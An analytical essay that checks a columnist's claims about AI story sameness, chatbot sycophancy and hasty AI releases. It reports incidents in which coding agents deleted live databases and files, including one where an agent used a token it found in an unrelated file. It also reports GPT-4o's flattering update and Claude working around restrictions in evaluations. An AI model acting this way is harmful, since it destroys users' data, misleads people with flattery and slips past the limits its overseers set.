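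Developers also choose which machine-written text to keep. This removes the nonsense about jackrabbits, but it can also make the training data more uniform if the people or programs choosing the text favour one kind of story. A company could therefore avoid the decline in quality that Shumailov and colleagues produced and still end up with a chatbot that keeps writing about lighthouses.

### Whether the output is getting worse

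The prediction that output would keep getting worse has not held up so far. Models kept improving on most measured tasks in 2026, and Google's AI Overviews became more accurate after the company moved to a newer Gemini. Fiction is a fairer test of this column, and the news about AI fiction since June has also gone against Mahdawi. In August, dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reported research published by Cambridge University Press. The same month, TIME's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) reported a study in which AI storytelling did better than human storytelling.

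Those results concern the quality of AI stories, but the Elias problem is their similarity to each other. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories from ten models with human stories, taking the prompts and human stories from the WritingPrompts forum. Human judges and three automatic methods rated how similar the narratives were, and the models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The most advanced models in particular converged on a generic narrative that was close to an individual human's story but lacked the variety found across many authors. This suggests that the repetition Hamilton and Mimno found at Cornell is not limited to the mostly small, cheap models they tested.

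The usual remedies did little in Thennal D K and Hatzel's tests, including telling the model what to avoid and raising the temperature, a setting that gives less likely words a better chance. The example of the ten names shows why a higher temperature may not help much. Doubling the temperature from its normal value takes the square root of each name's weight, so a model that chose Elias 99% of the time would still choose him 78% of the time.

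The essay *mode collapse*, on the writer Gwern's website, offers a reason why companies put up with this. Post-training often makes the default answer much better, which customers notice at once. The loss of variety shows only across a large number of answers, and hardly any customer reads that many. A company that judged its chatbot one story at a time could honestly conclude that each new version was an improvement.

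Mahdawi's worry about sameness therefore holds up better than the forecast of decline, but it isn't clear whether the sameness is increasing. To find out, researchers would have to give Hamilton and Mimno's five prompts to each new generation of the same models and again count how often lighthouses appear in the responses.

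## The argument that companies release AI products too soon

Mahdawi's Elias Thorne column is about what happens to the models, while her column of 2 June 2026, "How will AI sycophancy change us?", is more about the people who buy and sell them. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Mahdawi builds on a point made by Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box. Executives see a demonstration of an AI product but miss the work needed to make it usable, so they overestimate the technology and become keen to replace staff with it. Meanwhile, the industry releases products without proper stress tests, and the products fail. Chatbots make this worse, because a powerful person who asks one about a plan will probably hear that it is excellent. Mahdawi calls the near-religious reverence for the technology "AI-theism".

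Any of these steps could be true without the next. An executive can overrate AI and still test it properly. A company can also know how unreliable its product is and release it anyway because a rival is about to do the same, so early releases don't require the inflated expectations that Gartner's hype cycle describes.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

The column's main example is PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Together they formed an AI agent, a model connected to tools that let it take actions such as changing files or databases.

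The founder, Jer Crane, tells the story in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the software. It ran into a login detail that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It did this using a token, a string of characters that works as a digital key, which it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them.

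Mahdawi quotes an article that Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything. By 27 April Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The data was therefore missing for about three days. That is serious for a car rental firm over a weekend, but anyone who read only Crane's article would think that three months of bookings had been permanently lost.

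Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete a database. The two companies disagree about why it could. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for limited ones for years. Abdelwahab says Railway has tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

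Railway also gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through its website, but deleted a volume immediately when a program sent the same instruction. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Yet when another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the command deleted data permanently and immediately, as the documentation stated. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs.

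The model deserves some of the blame. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and a careful contractor who found a stray key would not have used it. Crane's favourite evidence is weaker. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it produced a "confession" that it had violated every principle it had been given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far. An angry question tends to get an apology, whether or not the apology describes what happened inside the model. The rule quoted in the confession also covers only destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, although the rule was obviously meant to prevent destructive actions.

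A model can ignore written rules of this kind. Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop an agent from damaging live systems, but they did not stop this one. Crane sensibly proposes putting the limits in the tokens and in the hosting company's interface, where a model can't ignore them. PocketOS was also at fault because it had no recent backup of its own for a database that other businesses relied on. But Railway's lack of a delay probably did the most harm, since a delay would have reduced the agent's mistake to an inconvenience.

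The case supports only part of Mahdawi's argument. Railway designed its interface for engineers' scripts, and giving agents access to it was hasty. Crane complains similarly that the industry is connecting agents to live systems "faster than it's building the safety architecture". But nothing in the story suggests that a demonstration dazzled an executive or that PocketOS wanted to replace its staff. The nearest thing to AI-theism is Crane's trust in the most expensive model available and in the safety claims of the companies selling the tools.

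AI coding agents have wrongly deleted data more than once. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These cases show that the problem has outlasted several generations of models, but not how common it is, because journalists don't report the sessions in which an agent deletes nothing.

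### What flattery does to people

The evidence on sycophancy is better. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

One test of this, in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models cleared them 51% of the time. Random guessing between the two verdicts would also have cleared about half. Since the test included no blameless writers, it can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement.

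Another test, with 3,027 requests for advice, is more convincing because people had answered the same requests. The human answers endorsed the user's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 47% higher. The preprint's charts show this as a difference from the human rate, which suggests that the 47% is in percentage points and the models' rate was about 86%. These rates exclude answers that took no clear side, which were most of a typical model's answers. When the team counted those answers in other ways, the models still endorsed the user's behaviour more often than people did.

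The published study also includes three experiments with 2,405 people. In one of them, which the preprint describes, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to make amends. Because the other version was told to treat the user as morally wrong, some of the gap may come from people taking criticism seriously, and the experiment doesn't show how flattery compares with balanced advice.

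The effects may build up over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports an experiment in which people used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks. By the end, they were almost as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their interactions with real people. When they had a choice, most preferred the sycophantic chatbot, and they said this was because they felt understood rather than because of the quality of the advice.

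A paper in the Lancet Psychiatry deals with a more serious danger, delusions associated with chatbot use. *Characterizing the spiral*, another 2026 paper, suggests that the feeling of being understood can itself draw a person in, whatever the chatbot agrees with. It cites a finding that people kept talking longer to chatbots that endorsed their delusions. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because someone with a strong delusion may talk longer and give the chatbot more to endorse.

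None of this research looked at executives deciding whether to launch a product or dismiss a department. Cheng and colleagues found much the same effect whatever people's personality or attitude to AI, so there's no reason to think executives are immune. But engineers, lawyers and eventually customers can object to a product launch, while a quarrel between friends usually has no outsider to step in. Mahdawi's claim that flattery worsens powerful people's judgement is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

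### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

Mahdawi also claims that companies built sycophancy into their chatbots for profit. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it can arise without anyone planning it. During post-training, OpenAI favours the answers that score best on a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

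Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality makes up 80% of the total score and approval the rest, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If quality makes up only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. Someone could make this change without wanting flattery, because giving users' opinions a bit more weight sounds like good customer service.

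Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

So "built in" is probably wrong about the mechanism, at least in this case. Profit still matters, because a company has commercial reasons to care what users like. In the preprint, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality, and their stated likelihood of using the model again was 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to remove the trait. However, these figures reflect what people said, not whether they subscribed. OpenAI also withdrew its update within days,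 even though early testers had liked it. The profit motive better explains why milder flattery persists than where flattery came from.

The GPT-4o update is stronger evidence of haste than PocketOS is. It did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its release checks did not include a test for it. The company sided with the trial users and launched the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the old version. It later said the launch was "the wrong call".

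This supports Mahdawi's complaint about stress tests. OpenAI knew about a specific risk, didn't test for it and overruled the people who had noticed something. But OpenAI needed a different test, not just more time, because another month of the same trial would only have collected more thumbs-up ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

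The episode also indirectly supports the claim about flattery. By OpenAI's account, the model pleased the trial users, and their approval, rather than any direct effect on executives, persuaded the company to release it.

### Whether executives overestimate AI

Research on programmers supports Levie's point about the work that a demonstration leaves out. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to review the code, test it, make it work with everything else and decide whether anyone wants the product. An executive who watched only the coding would greatly overestimate the tool.

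On the other hand, some demands that sound like hype can be met. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and quality did not obviously fall, since the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The true gain may be smaller, because a target like that encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces. The two studies are compatible, because a pull request is only a small part of the work needed to finish a product.

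The technology is also improving quickly enough that past overestimates of its abilities now look reasonable. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model can complete it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. An executive who expected agents to do a day's programming was wrong in the spring of 2025 but right by the autumn of 2026. Anyone still judging AI by Google's advice about glue and pizza would have underestimated it.

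A model that completes each task half the time, though, will complete five in a row only about 3% of the time, assuming success on one doesn't affect the next. Those tasks also have answers that somebody can check, unlike many office tasks. And a model's ability doesn't determine how much access it should have. PocketOS was using one of the strongest models on the market, and a better model with the same token could have deleted the same database.

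Executives therefore seem to overestimate how much finished work AI will deliver more than they overestimate its abilities, which is close to what Levie said. This is a good reason for them to keep the staff who review and test the work, but not to dismiss AI as mostly hype.

### Testing and gradual release

AI companies have a serious argument for releasing products before they are perfect. OpenAI writes that its tests won't catch everything and that real-world use reveals subtler problems, such as changes in tone. A company can try a model on a small group, fix the problems that appear, and then offer it to more people. The withdrawn update partly supports this approach. The problem became clear after two days of wider use, whereas weeks of further lab testing might have missed it, and reversing the update took about a day.

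But gradual release works only if the company measures the right thing while the group is small. OpenAI measured whether people in a small trial were pleased, then released the update to a product with 500 million weekly users. Restoring the old model couldn't take back advice that people had already followed. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch and, in some cases, to offer new versions to volunteers first. Railway's 48-hour delay similarly gives people time to notice a database mistake while they can still undo it.

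Testing is also dangerous once agents can act on the outside world. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported that month. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

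These disclosures complicate the charge that companies don't test. Anthropic was testing, and the tests caused some of the trouble, so delaying a product's release would not have prevented that trouble. But Anthropic had given the agents access to the live internet too soon. In most of Anthropic's cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping, much as the agent at PocketOS did when its login details didn't match.
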